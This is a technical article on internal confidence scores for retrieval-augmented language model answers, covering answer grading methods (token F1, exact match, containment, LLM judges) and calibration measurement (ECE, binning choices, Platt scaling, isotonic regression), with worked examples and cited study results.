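# Internal confidence scores as a sign of reliability in retrieval-augmented answers

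## Retrieval-augmented answers and how their quality is scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question with the help of documents fetched for that question and added to its prompt. Search assistants and company help desks use RAG because a model's training data end at some date and leave out private documents, and because readers can check the answer against its sources. RAG answers are still sometimes wrong. A confidence score is a number given to a single answer that should be higher for better answers, so that software can decide which answers to show and which to withhold. Many of these scores use internal signals, which are quantities taken from the model's computation, such as the probability of each word in the answer, rather than from what the model writes about how sure it is.

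Testing an internal confidence score requires knowing both the confidence and the quality of every answer. Confidence is easy to obtain, but quality has to come from comparing the answer with a reference answer, and the usual methods of comparison give different results from human readers often enough to change the outcome of the test.

### One question, step by step

To answer a question such as which stadium Manchester United play their home matches at, a retriever searches a collection of texts, often all of English Wikipedia split into short passages, and returns the few that best fit the question. BM25, an old formula still in wide use, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. A dense retriever converts the question and every passage into vectors, or lists of numbers, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.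 *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) used the top five passages from BM25. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) used dense retrievers and, for questions sent to Google, kept eight passages out of 21 million.

A program then pastes the passages into a prompt. Adlakha and colleagues use a template that opens with an instruction ("Please answer the following question given the following passages"), lists each passage under its title, gives the question and ends with the word "Answer:". The model does not change. It processes the passages as text like the rest of the prompt, and may use them, ignore them or mix them with what it learned in training.

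The model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one, the program appends that token to the text, and the model runs again. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, while other rules draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Under any of these rules, each token in the finished answer has a recorded probability, which depends on the instruction, the passages, the question and the tokens already written. For example, "Trafford" is almost certain to follow "Old" in any context about football, so the probability of "Old" contains most of the information about this answer.

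### Missing, ignored and misread evidence

The simplest failure is that the needed passage never reaches the prompt. Jain and Vedam caused this deliberately in two models (Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2), using questions that need more than one passage. Deleting a supporting passage, or replacing it with one on a related topic that did not support the answer, lowered correctness substantially. Deleting both supporting passages lowered it far more than deleting either alone. Adding a second copy of a good passage often left the answer unchanged.

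A model can also be given the evidence and show no sign of using it. Adlakha and colleagues gave the model Flan-T5 a passage explaining that pencils never contained lead and asked when graphite replaced lead in pencils. It answered "1835", a date with no basis in the passage. Misreadings are harder to notice. Given a passage that put dragonflies' maximum speed at 22–34 mph and their average cruising speed at about 9.9 mph, GPT-3.5 followed the text closely but got the figures wrong, giving a maximum of around 30 mph and a cruising speed of "about 10-15 miles per hour".

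Refusing to answer is also an error if the retrieved passage contained the evidence. When the instruction allowed the reply "I don't know", the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 declined more than half the questions in each of three question sets, although the right passage was in its prompt. Alpaca, another small model from that year, almost never declined, even when the passage was irrelevant. Both models are old, and their rates are a poor guide to current ones, but it is still possible for a model to refuse when it has the evidence or answer when it doesn't.

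Retrieval-augmented answers are scored on two separate standards, correctness and faithfulness. An answer is correct if it matches a reference answer, and faithful if the retrieved documents support it, whether or not it is true. Suppose a model is asked when the American Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence. If the retrieved passages don't give the date and the model answers "4 July 1776" from its training, the answer is correct but unfaithful. An answer of "4 July 1778", copied from a misprint in a passage, would be faithful but wrong. Mixed cases are common. When asked where the band One Direction are from, GPT-3.5 gave the reference answer, London, and added Mullingar, which is true of one member but appeared nowhere in the passages.

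Adlakha and colleagues gave models the right passage and asked annotators whether it supported the models' answers. Of 544 answers, the annotators found 85.3% fully supported, 9% partly supported and 5.7% unsupported. So even with the right passage, about one in seven of these models' answers had some unsupported content.

Research on confidence scores has mostly neglected faithfulness. Of 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested their scores against correctness and 11 against grounding, which covers both whether the context supports the answer and whether the model used that context. A reported success therefore nearly always means that a score predicted correctness, and there is much less evidence for operators who need answers supported by the sources.

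### The simplest confidence score

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer under the model. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat this probability as the basic confidence score for generated text. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a score of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

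The trouble is length. Every factor is below 1, so each further token pulls the product down. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, gets 0.35, slightly less than the three-token answer, although the model never hesitated as it did over the 0.5. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean, which for an answer of n tokens is the n-th root of the product:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

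Programs compute the length-normalised token probability by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities and taking the exponential of the result. It is 0.71 (the cube root of 0.36) for the three-token answer and 0.9 for the ten-token answer. Computing it takes almost no work beyond generating the answer, and researchers use it as a baseline for more elaborate signals from attention weights or hidden states.

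The score is a product of token probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1, but nothing in its calculation makes it the probability that the answer is correct. For example, a model may split its probability between "Old Trafford" and "The stadium is Old Trafford", which lowers the score even though both phrasings give the same fact.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

Most tests use questions that come with one or more short reference answers. Token F1 measures the overlap in words. Both strings first go through a normalisation that became standard with the question set SQuAD: lower case, no punctuation, no articles ("a", "an", "the"). Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

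F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) specifies that a repeated word counts as a match only as many times as it appears in both the answer and the reference. If a question has several references, the highest score is used.

A correct answer and a wrong one can have the same F1 score. Suppose the reference is "Old Trafford" and the answer is "The stadium is Old Trafford". Scoring drops the article, which leaves four words, two of which match, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. If the reference is "4 July 1776" and the answer is "4 July 1778", two of the three words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. No F1 threshold can separate these two answers, even though the first is correct but a little wordy and the second gives the wrong year.

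F1 falls as an answer gets longer, even if the added words are accurate. If an n-word answer contains the whole r-word reference, then F1 = 2r / (n + r). With a two-word reference, a ten-word answer scores 0.33 and a twenty-word answer scores 0.18, though both may be correct. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, tested on questions about long conversations, averaged an F1 of 18.7%, 36.1% or 52.9% depending on which of three answering prompts it received. The paper attributes the entire 34-point difference to the length of the answers.

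Exact match is stricter. An answer scores 1 if it equals a reference, usually after the same normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Both answers above score 0. RAG papers commonly report exact match alongside token F1. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) reports both before using a language model as a grader.

Containment counts an answer as correct if the reference occurs anywhere in it, so it correctly passes the wordy stadium answer and fails the wrong date. Several papers call this rule exact match, which causes some confusion. The rule often passes answers that contain too much, such as a copy of the retrieved passages or a list of five stadiums. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) partly fixes this with a length cap. Containment no longer counts if an answer has more than five times as many tokens as the reference and exceeds it by more than fifteen tokens. An answer that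 doesn't pass by containment needs a token F1 of 0.8. This combined rule also scores both examples correctly.

In the remaining method, a second language model, called a "judge", compares the answer with the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) sets out the standard protocol, in which the judge receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer and returns a verdict. The verdict can be a graded score. For example, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a metric in the software library RAGAS that has a model rate the match as 0, 2 or 4 under each of two prompts, which present the texts in different orders. The metric divides each rating by 4 and averages the two results, so ratings of 2 and 4 give 0.75. It uses two prompts because judges can favour a text for its position.

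### The question sets

Five sets of questions recur in this field:

- HotpotQA asks questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages.
- Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google's search engine, and the version used for RAG keeps those with short answers in Wikipedia.
- TriviaQA contains quiz questions, with lists of alternative names as references.
- PopQA asks simple questions about people, places and works that range from famous to obscure.
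- SQuAD contains questions that crowd workers wrote about a given Wikipedia paragraph, each with a stretch of that paragraph as its answer.

Reference answers in these datasets are short. Adlakha and colleagues counted an average of 2.16 words for Natural Questions and 2.46 for HotpotQA. A chat model that replies in a full sentence is therefore at a disadvantage under token F1, even if its answer is correct.

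### Agreement with human readers

Adlakha and colleagues showed the size of this disadvantage by having people judge 1,200 answers to questions for which the retriever had found the right passage. The readers accepted 961 answers, but only 22% of those got full marks on exact match. Token F1 averaged 0.45 for the accepted answers and 0.10 for the rejected ones. It therefore carries some information about correctness, but its average should not be read as the share of right answers, since a group made up entirely of right answers of this kind would average 0.45. Of the accepted answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% had simply said more than the reference answer did.

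Later studies with better judges support the same conclusion. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared several criteria with human labels on 1,288 answers. The average correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.85 for the judge Qwen 2.5 72B. F1 remained well below the judge at other thresholds, with a correlation of 0.45 at 0.3 and 0.24 at 0.8. The low figures for exact match and F1 probably overstate their gap with the judge, because the labelled sample seems to contain too many of exact match's failures. None of the labelled answers from Llama 3.1 70B matched its reference exactly, although 61% of that model's answers did on one of the four full question sets. The ranking of the criteria is therefore more believable than the size of the differences between them. The judge did worse on questions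 about occupations, where its correlation with human labels was 0.35, because answers often listed more or fewer jobs than the reference.

Containment does better than exact match but much worse than a judge. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) measured agreement with a human majority using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Containment scored between 0.28 and 0.61. Single judges scored 0.73 to 0.97 on three question sets, including HotpotQA and Natural Questions, but only 0.30 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. Part of that drop is an artefact, since kappa falls when nearly all answers are right. Nearly all of containment's errors were right answers marked wrong; among 7,500 verdicts, the researchers found only 11 wrong answers that it had accepted.

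The direction of a grader's error matters as much as its size. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) took 998 answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA questions from five older systems and had annotators fact-check 400 of them without seeing the references. The table shows the average score that each grader withheld from right answers and gave to wrong ones.

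| Grader | Withheld from right answers | Given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Containment | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Language model, right-or-wrong verdict | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| FactForm | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Feng and colleagues propose a grader called FactForm, which accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise checks the answer against evidence retrieved for the question. It improves on the ordinary judge because some references are defective, and even a capable judge that relies only on the reference can reject correct answers when the reference is incomplete. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers marked incorrect in the source data were factually correct.

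In other studies, the strictness of judges varies with the task. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge and a human annotator agreed on 98% of answers to questions with a single answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which concerns questions about statutes, agreement was 88.3%. The judge marked 10.8% of answers wrong when they were right, for example because they were less specific than the reference, and 0.9% right when they were wrong. For list answers, *ListQA* (2026) found a kappa of 0.79 between judge and humans over 3,313 list items, somewhat higher than the agreement between humans and a word-overlap threshold.

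Judge models can also reject an answer that matches the reference exactly, a mistake that string comparison cannot make. Badshah and Sajjad describe a case in which Mistral 7B was asked to check the answer "Hermann Müller" against the reference "Hermann Müller", for the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles. It marked the answer wrong and gave another name as justification. Mistral 7B is a small model, and better ones should do this less, but the case shows that instructing a judge to follow the reference does not guarantee that it will.

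Long answers are hard to score by any criterion. Exact match marks them wrong, token F1 falls with every added word, and containment becomes easier to pass by accident. Judges can handle different wording, but Badshah and Sajjad found that they overrated some elaborate answers for their detail and underrated some concise ones. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) includes a small check, with one of its authors as the human reader, in which word overlap and a judge both worked well for short answers, but long ones were substantially harder to grade by any method. When answers are short names, token F1 can be good enough for some purposes. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) used it in place of a judge to decide whether two sampled answers mean the same. The resulting confidence scores separated right from wrong answers almost as well as with a judge on HotpotQA,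 but clearly worse for two of three models on MS MARCO, where wording varies more.

### Grading errors in tests of confidence

Few researchers check their grader. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 39% used judges, 28% used word-overlap measures, 21% used exact or fuzzy matching and 9% used human labels. Of the 61 papers that automated the grading, 14 compared it with human judgement.

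Random grading errors would only add noise to a comparison between confidence scores. Errors can bias the comparison when they depend on something that also affects the confidence score, and answer length is the obvious candidate. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed this by using the number of tokens in the answer as a deliberately uninformative confidence score. It competed with serious methods when answers were graded by word overlap, but came last when a language model judged them. The product of token probabilities also benefits from word-overlap grading, because both it and token F1 fall as answers get longer, whether or not the longer answers are worse.

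The geometric mean can have the opposite problem. If "Old" has a probability of 0.5 and "Trafford" 0.99, the bare name has a geometric mean of 0.70 and an F1 of 1. If the answer instead begins with "The stadium is", with a probability of 0.95 for each added word, the geometric mean rises to 0.84 while F1 drops to 0.67. Both versions give the same fact, and the model is equally unsure of it. In a test that mixes terse and wordy answers, this mismatch would count against the confidence score.

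Grading errors do the most harm to the rankings of the best confidence scores. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven confidence and uncertainty measures by how well each separated right from wrong answers, first with human labels and then with automatic ones. For one model on TriviaQA, the measure ranked first under human labels had an average rank of 1.5 with good graders and 6.3 with bad ones. Exact match was among the bad graders in their detailed example, also on TriviaQA.

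Feng and colleagues found that mislabelled answers had led them to choose the wrong rules for turning a model's stated confidence into a probability. They compared rules using the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and a label of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one rule gives a right answer a probability of 1.00 and another gives it 0.72. With the correct label of 1, their errors are 0 and 0.08. If exact match misses the answer and the label becomes 0, the errors are 1 and 0.52, so the rule giving the lower probability looks far better. In their pilot, exact match missed 42% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so every labelling error favoured lower probabilities. The rules chosen with those labels seemed to improve on the raw confidence by 0.239 but were actually worse by 0.103. With an acceptance threshold of 0.8, they let through 57 fewer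 right answers per 100 and stopped only 8 more wrong ones.

The pilot had only 141 usable answers, and on new questions the loss shrank to 0.017, which is small enough to be due to chance. The same arithmetic applies to confidence scores from any source, including those computed from token probabilities.

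## Calibration: comparing a score with average quality in bins

A confidence score is calibrated if readers can take its values literally. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this means that 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are right, 90% of those with a score of 0.9 are right, and so on along the scale. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, write the condition as

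E[Y | S] = S

where S is the score, Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E[Y | S] is the average of Y among all cases with that score. Their example is a radiologist who gives each patient in a group a 30% probability of pneumonia, and who is calibrated if 30% of the group have it. Calibration is a property of groups, so no single answer can show whether a score of 0.7 was justified.

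Liu and colleagues extend the definition to graded quality by replacing Y with any function that rates an answer. If that function is token F1, answers with a confidence score of 0.7 should have an average F1 of 0.7. That average could come from 70 perfect answers and 30 with an F1 of 0, or from 100 answers that each have an F1 of 0.7.

A score that is calibrated for correctness will usually not be calibrated for F1. Suppose a score gave the exact probability that a human reader would accept each answer. Using the average F1 that Adlakha and colleagues found for accepted and rejected answers, answers with a score of 0.9 would have an average F1 of 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.42. The score would be perfectly calibrated for correctness but look overconfident by almost 0.5 when compared with F1, only because the answers were wordy.

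### A worked example

Few answers share the same score, so researchers group answers into intervals of the confidence scale, called bins, and compare the average score with the average quality in each bin. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Average F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 70 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
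| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 700 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

A reliability diagram plots these averages, with confidence on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis. A calibrated score gives points on the diagonal. Here the two leftmost points lie above the diagonal, where average quality is higher than average confidence, and the other three lie progressively further below it. Average quality rises from each bin to the next, but much less than confidence does.

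Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It multiplies each bin's gap, taken without its sign, by the bin's share of the answers, and adds up the results:

ECE = 0.03 × 0.15 + 0.07 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.24 + 0.70 × 0.36 = 0.294

The top bin contributes 0.252 of this total. When confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale, as they often do, ECE mostly measures calibration in one bin.

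### How the choice of bins changes the result

The bins in the table have equal width. The alternative is to sort the answers by score and cut the list into groups of equal size. With five groups of 200, the same invented answers might look like this:

| Group | Average confidence | Average F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 200 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Next 200 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Next 200 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
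| Next 200 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Highest 200 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

With equal-count bins, ECE is now 0.282. These bins more finely divide the crowded top of the scale, where F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.61, but they group the underconfident answers at the bottom with overconfident ones, so the two errors partly cancel. Putting all 1,000 answers in a single bin also gives 0.282, the difference between average confidence (0.793) and average F1 (0.511).

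Merging neighbouring bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged. The effect is small in this example because the score is too high almost everywhere. It can be large when the score is too high in some bins and too low in others. Suppose 200 answers average 0.82 in confidence and 0.92 in quality, and another 200 average 0.98 in confidence and 0.88 in quality. In separate bins they give an ECE of 0.10. In one bin both averages are 0.90, so the ECE is zero.

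Real scores show the same sensitivity. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 and computed ECE in several ways from the same outputs. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins, while LLaMA-4-Maverick had 0.115 and 0.078. With 20 equal-width bins, ECE rose to 0.102 for GPT-5.2 and 0.145 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Another table in the paper gives somewhat lower ten-bin values for the same models and test, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Stated confidence is an extreme case, since the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies and most bins were nearly empty.

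The number of bins can also change a comparison between signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, on 842 questions put to Qwen2.5 models. With 10 bins, their calibration errors were almost equal, at 0.033 for stated confidence and 0.034 for the probe. With 15 bins, the errors were 0.037 and 0.050, and the probe looked clearly worse.

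### Sampling error and bias

Each bin average is an estimate from a limited number of answers. Its standard error is the standard deviation of quality within the bin, divided by the square root of the number of answers. When answers are short, many have an F1 of 0 or 1, so a standard deviation of 0.45 is realistic (the largest possible value for a quantity between 0 and 1 is 0.5). The standard error is then about 0.08 (0.45/√30) for the 30 answers in the lowest bin of the first table, and about 0.02 (0.45/√700) for the 700 in the highest.

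The lowest bin has an average F1 of 0.30, and two standard errors either way give a range of about 0.14 to 0.46 for the true average. The bin's average confidence of 0.15 is inside that range, so the apparent underconfidence could be chance. The rise in F1 from 0.30 to 0.34 between the two lowest bins could also be chance, since the standard error of that difference is about 0.10. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the overconfidence in the highest bin. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a reliability diagram omits the number of answers in each bin.

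ECE also ignores the sign of each gap, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling out. For a perfectly calibrated score, the expected gap in a bin of n answers is about 0.8 times the standard error. If 200 answers fall evenly into 15 bins, with a standard deviation of 0.45, a perfectly calibrated score will have an average ECE of about 0.10. With 10,000 answers, it will be about 0.014.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They generated scores that resembled those of image classifiers and set the true relation between score and accuracy, so they could compare the measured error with the true one. Binned ECE was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. For other models it could be too low, because wide bins hide real errors, or too high, because small samples create false ones. The best number of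 bins grew with the number of examples, and equal-count bins were consistently less biased than the equal-width bins that most studies used.

The bias affected the choice of correction method. For each of ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used calibration measures to choose one of three methods for correcting the scores. Their choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers when they used the usual measure, with 15 equal-width bins, and for seven when they used their own.

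That measure, the monotonic sweep, uses equal-count bins and keeps adding bins as long as average accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. It relies on accuracy rising with confidence, which is a reasonable assumption for the classifiers in the study but less safe for an arbitrary signal from inside a language model. If the highest scores belong to worse answers, the sweep may stop at a few wide bins and hide the problem. An older remedy, the debiased estimator, calculates how much of each bin's gap chance would produce and subtracts it. It did better than the sweep when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated.

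Theoretical work has since made the trade-off more exact. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived upper limits on the bias for both kinds of bins and used them to find the number of bins that keeps it lowest. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a corrected estimate for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. The estimate's distribution approaches a normal curve, so researchers can calculate a margin of error.

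None of these remedies makes up for a small test set. In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues that allowed a 5% false positive rate, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. Many question-answering tests use a few hundred or a few thousand questions, so a difference of one or two points of ECE between two methods often means little.

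Language-model papers measure calibration in different ways. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the monotonic sweep throughout. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins for its main results and also reports equal-count bins and a smoothed estimate without bins. Margins of error for the smoothed estimate come from bootstrapping, which means recomputing it on many random resamples of the data. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) follows the older convention of 15 bins.

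### Scores that were never probabilities

Some internal scores do not lie between 0 and 1. Perplexity, for example, is the reciprocal of the length-normalised token probability, so it starts at 1 and has no upper limit. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation* rescaled such scores to fit the range before computing ECE. One of its methods maps the scores' usual range linearly onto 0 to 1. Another standardises the scores and applies an S-shaped curve. These rescaled scores had the best ECE. When the researchers applied the same rescaling to every score, perplexity and entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens) were still best, but the others improved too. Part of any ECE result for such scores is therefore due to the rescaling.

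A score within the range can be just as poor an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Token probabilities fall when a model divides probability among several valid answers, and easily predicted words raise the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) set out to correct the first problem in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*.

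Such a score can still rank answers correctly. For example, a score that always equals the cube root of the true probability of being right would be 0.5 for answers that are right 12.5% of the time, 0.8 for those right 51% of the time, and 0.9 for those right 73% of the time. A higher score would always mean a better chance of being right, but none of these three scores is close to the true probability.

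### Repairing the scale

Miscalibrated scores can be corrected with a function that maps raw scores to expected quality, fitted on answers whose quality is already known. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a and b. In a common form, the new score is σ(a × logit(s) + b), where s is the raw score, logit(s) is the logarithm of s/(1 − s), and σ is the inverse of the logit. Changing b moves all scores up or down, while changing a stretches or compresses them. As long as a is positive, a higher raw score gives a higher new score.

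Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape. It sorts the answers by score and averages neighbouring groups whenever quality falls from one to the next. If four groups of equal size have average F1 values of 0.30, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.50, it merges the middle two and returns 0.30, 0.39, 0.39 and 0.50. This flexibility requires more data, because with few answers the steps will reflect random variation.

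*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva et al., 2024) applies calibration to graded answer quality. It distinguishes normalisation, which only brings scores into the range from 0 to 1, from calibration, which makes them match expected quality. Its method, Performance-Calibrated Confidence, has two versions. One replaces each answer's score with the average quality of its bin, which changes the order of the answers if a lower bin has a better average than a higher one. The other uses isotonic regression, which cannot put a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one.

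The answers used for fitting must be separate from those used for testing. Replacing each score with the average quality of its bin reduces ECE to zero on the same answers and bins, even if the original score is unrelated to quality.

For the invented answers in the first table, a suitable map would turn scores around 0.15 into 0.30, those around 0.52 into 0.40 and those around 0.92 into 0.56. The new scores would be well calibrated on similar answers, but nearly useless to an operator who wants to show only answers with an expected F1 of at least 0.8, because almost none would qualify. A rising map keeps the scores in the same order, apart from possible ties, so it cannot move a good answer with a low score above a bad answer with a high one. Measures that depend only on order, such as AUROC, stay the same under a strictly rising map.

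A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a score is useful. A program that gave all 1,000 invented answers a score of 0.511, their average F1, would have an ECE of zero and would say nothing about which answers to trust. Ghosh and colleagues show a milder case of this with a formula from weather forecasting. For right-or-wrong answers, the Brier score, averaged over all answers, splits into three parts:

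Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers. The comparison included stated confidence, the probe, and agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question.

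| Signal | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. Only 28% of the answers were right, and its recalibrated values stayed fairly close to that rate, never exceeding 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. Agreement among samples had twice the ECE of stated confidence but also twice the resolution. The models were small and answered without retrieved documents, so this ranking may not carry over to RAG. But in RAG too, a score that stays near the average accuracy can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones, so a calibration result needs to be reported with a measure of discrimination.

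### A rising but nearly flat diagram: CLIMB

*CLIMB* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAG system that answers questions about pictures using Wikipedia passages. The system selects five passages that overlap little, writes an answer from the best few, and then prompts a model to rate how well the evidence covers the answer, how consistent the answer is with the evidence and the picture, and how specific it is. These ratings yield a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system can then search the five passages for points the answer missed and try again, up to three times. It keeps a new answer only if the score rises, and stops once the score reaches 0.85. The bin test works the same way for this prompted score as for scores from token probabilities or hidden states.

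On the question set InfoSeek, accuracy was 32.1% for scores below 0.70, 34.3% from 0.70 to 0.80, 38.7% from 0.80 to 0.90, and 40.2% from 0.90 upwards. It rose at every step, but by only 8.1 percentage points in total. If the scores were read as probabilities, answers in the top bin should have been right about 50 percentage points more often. Gao and colleagues state that the score is a relative signal for accepting or refusing a revision, not a calibrated probability of correctness.

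The paper doesn't report how many answers are in each bin, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The standard error of the difference between the outer bins would be about 7 points with 100 answers in each, and the rise could easily be chance, but with 1,000 in each it would be about 2 points and the rise would be clear. The system's overall accuracy on this question set was 39.1%. If the bins cover the same answers as that figure, fewer than a fifth of them can have scored below 0.80, and the ECE would be above 0.3.

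The revision loop probably pushes scores up, because it keeps only revisions that raise the score, and some ratings are high by chance. One failure in the paper shows how a wrong answer can score higher after revision. Asked for the closest parent group of a parrot, the system gave the family, Psittaculidae, but the reference answer was a narrower group. The second round retrieved more passages on parrot classification, which gave the same wrong answer more consistent and specific support. The rating did not check whether the answer was at the right level of classification.

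### When the confidence is itself a distribution

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) aim to make an answer's wording match its reliability, because readers interpret phrases such as "probably" differently. They represent confidence as a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 defined by its average and its concentration. The curve can come from how readers perceive the wording, from agreement between sampled answers, or from token probabilities. In the token-probability method, the model answers each question 20 times, a second model groups the answers by meaning, and the length-normalised token probabilities in the largest group determine the curve.

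Platt scaling then corrects the average of the curve without changing its concentration. The system looks up five hedging phrases whose curves are close to the corrected one, and a language model rewrites the answer using these phrases. "Retrieval" in the method's name refers to this lookup, not to fetching evidence for the answer.

Ordinary ECE cannot handle such curves, since it needs one number per answer. Yeh and colleagues use the generalised ECE of Wang and colleagues, which spreads each answer over all the bins. An answer with 30% of its curve between 0.6 and 0.8 counts as 0.3 of an answer in that bin. The accuracy of a bin is then a weighted average:

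accuracy of bin m = Σ wₙₘ yₙ / Σ wₙₘ

where wₙₘ is the share of answer n's curve that lies in bin m, and yₙ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Average confidence is weighted in the same way. When each curve shrinks to a single point, the result is ordinary ECE. The spreading also makes the measure less sensitive to the number of bins.

However, values of the two measures are not comparable. Suppose half of all answers are right and every answer has a flat curve from 0 to 1. Each curve averages 0.5, so ordinary ECE on the averages is zero. With many narrow bins, generalised ECE is 0.25, because it counts the parts of the curve near 0 and 1 as errors. Only the confidence is graded here, and each answer is still either right or wrong, although F1 could replace yₙ in the formula.

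The researchers tested five open models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and SQuAD 2.0, which is closest to RAG because the prompt includes a paragraph. Token probabilities were too high on all three sets. On SQuAD 2.0, they averaged 0.84, while 56% of the answers were right. The researchers fitted each map on the first 30% of a set and tested it on the rest. Averaged over models and sets, Platt scaling cut the generalised ECE of token probability from 0.262 to 0.085. Isotonic regression and a map based on bin averages both reached 0.090, and temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number, reached 0.102. The results varied by 0.03 or more between models and sets, so the differences between maps are minor compared with the gain from using any of them.

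Maps fitted on one question set also reduced the error on the other two, because the scores were too high on all three and each map lowered them. A map that lowers scores would increase the error on questions where a model is underconfident.

Correction made the scores better calibrated but did little to help them rank better answers above worse ones. The token-probability scores had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.65 before correction, and Platt scaling with a positive slope cannot change AUROC because it keeps the scores in the same order. The clearest case is the perceived confidence of the wording on SQuAD 2.0. When this signal guided the rewriting, generalised ECE fell by 43%, but AUROC went from 0.498 to 0.488, which is no better than guessing.

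## Correlation and ranking, and what bin averages hide

Researchers usually measure how well a score separates good answers from bad ones by computing AUROC or the correlation between score and quality. The result of either can look much worse than a reliability diagram of the same data, because the average quality in each bin can rise in a perfect line even when the score is often wrong about individual answers.

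### Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and AUROC

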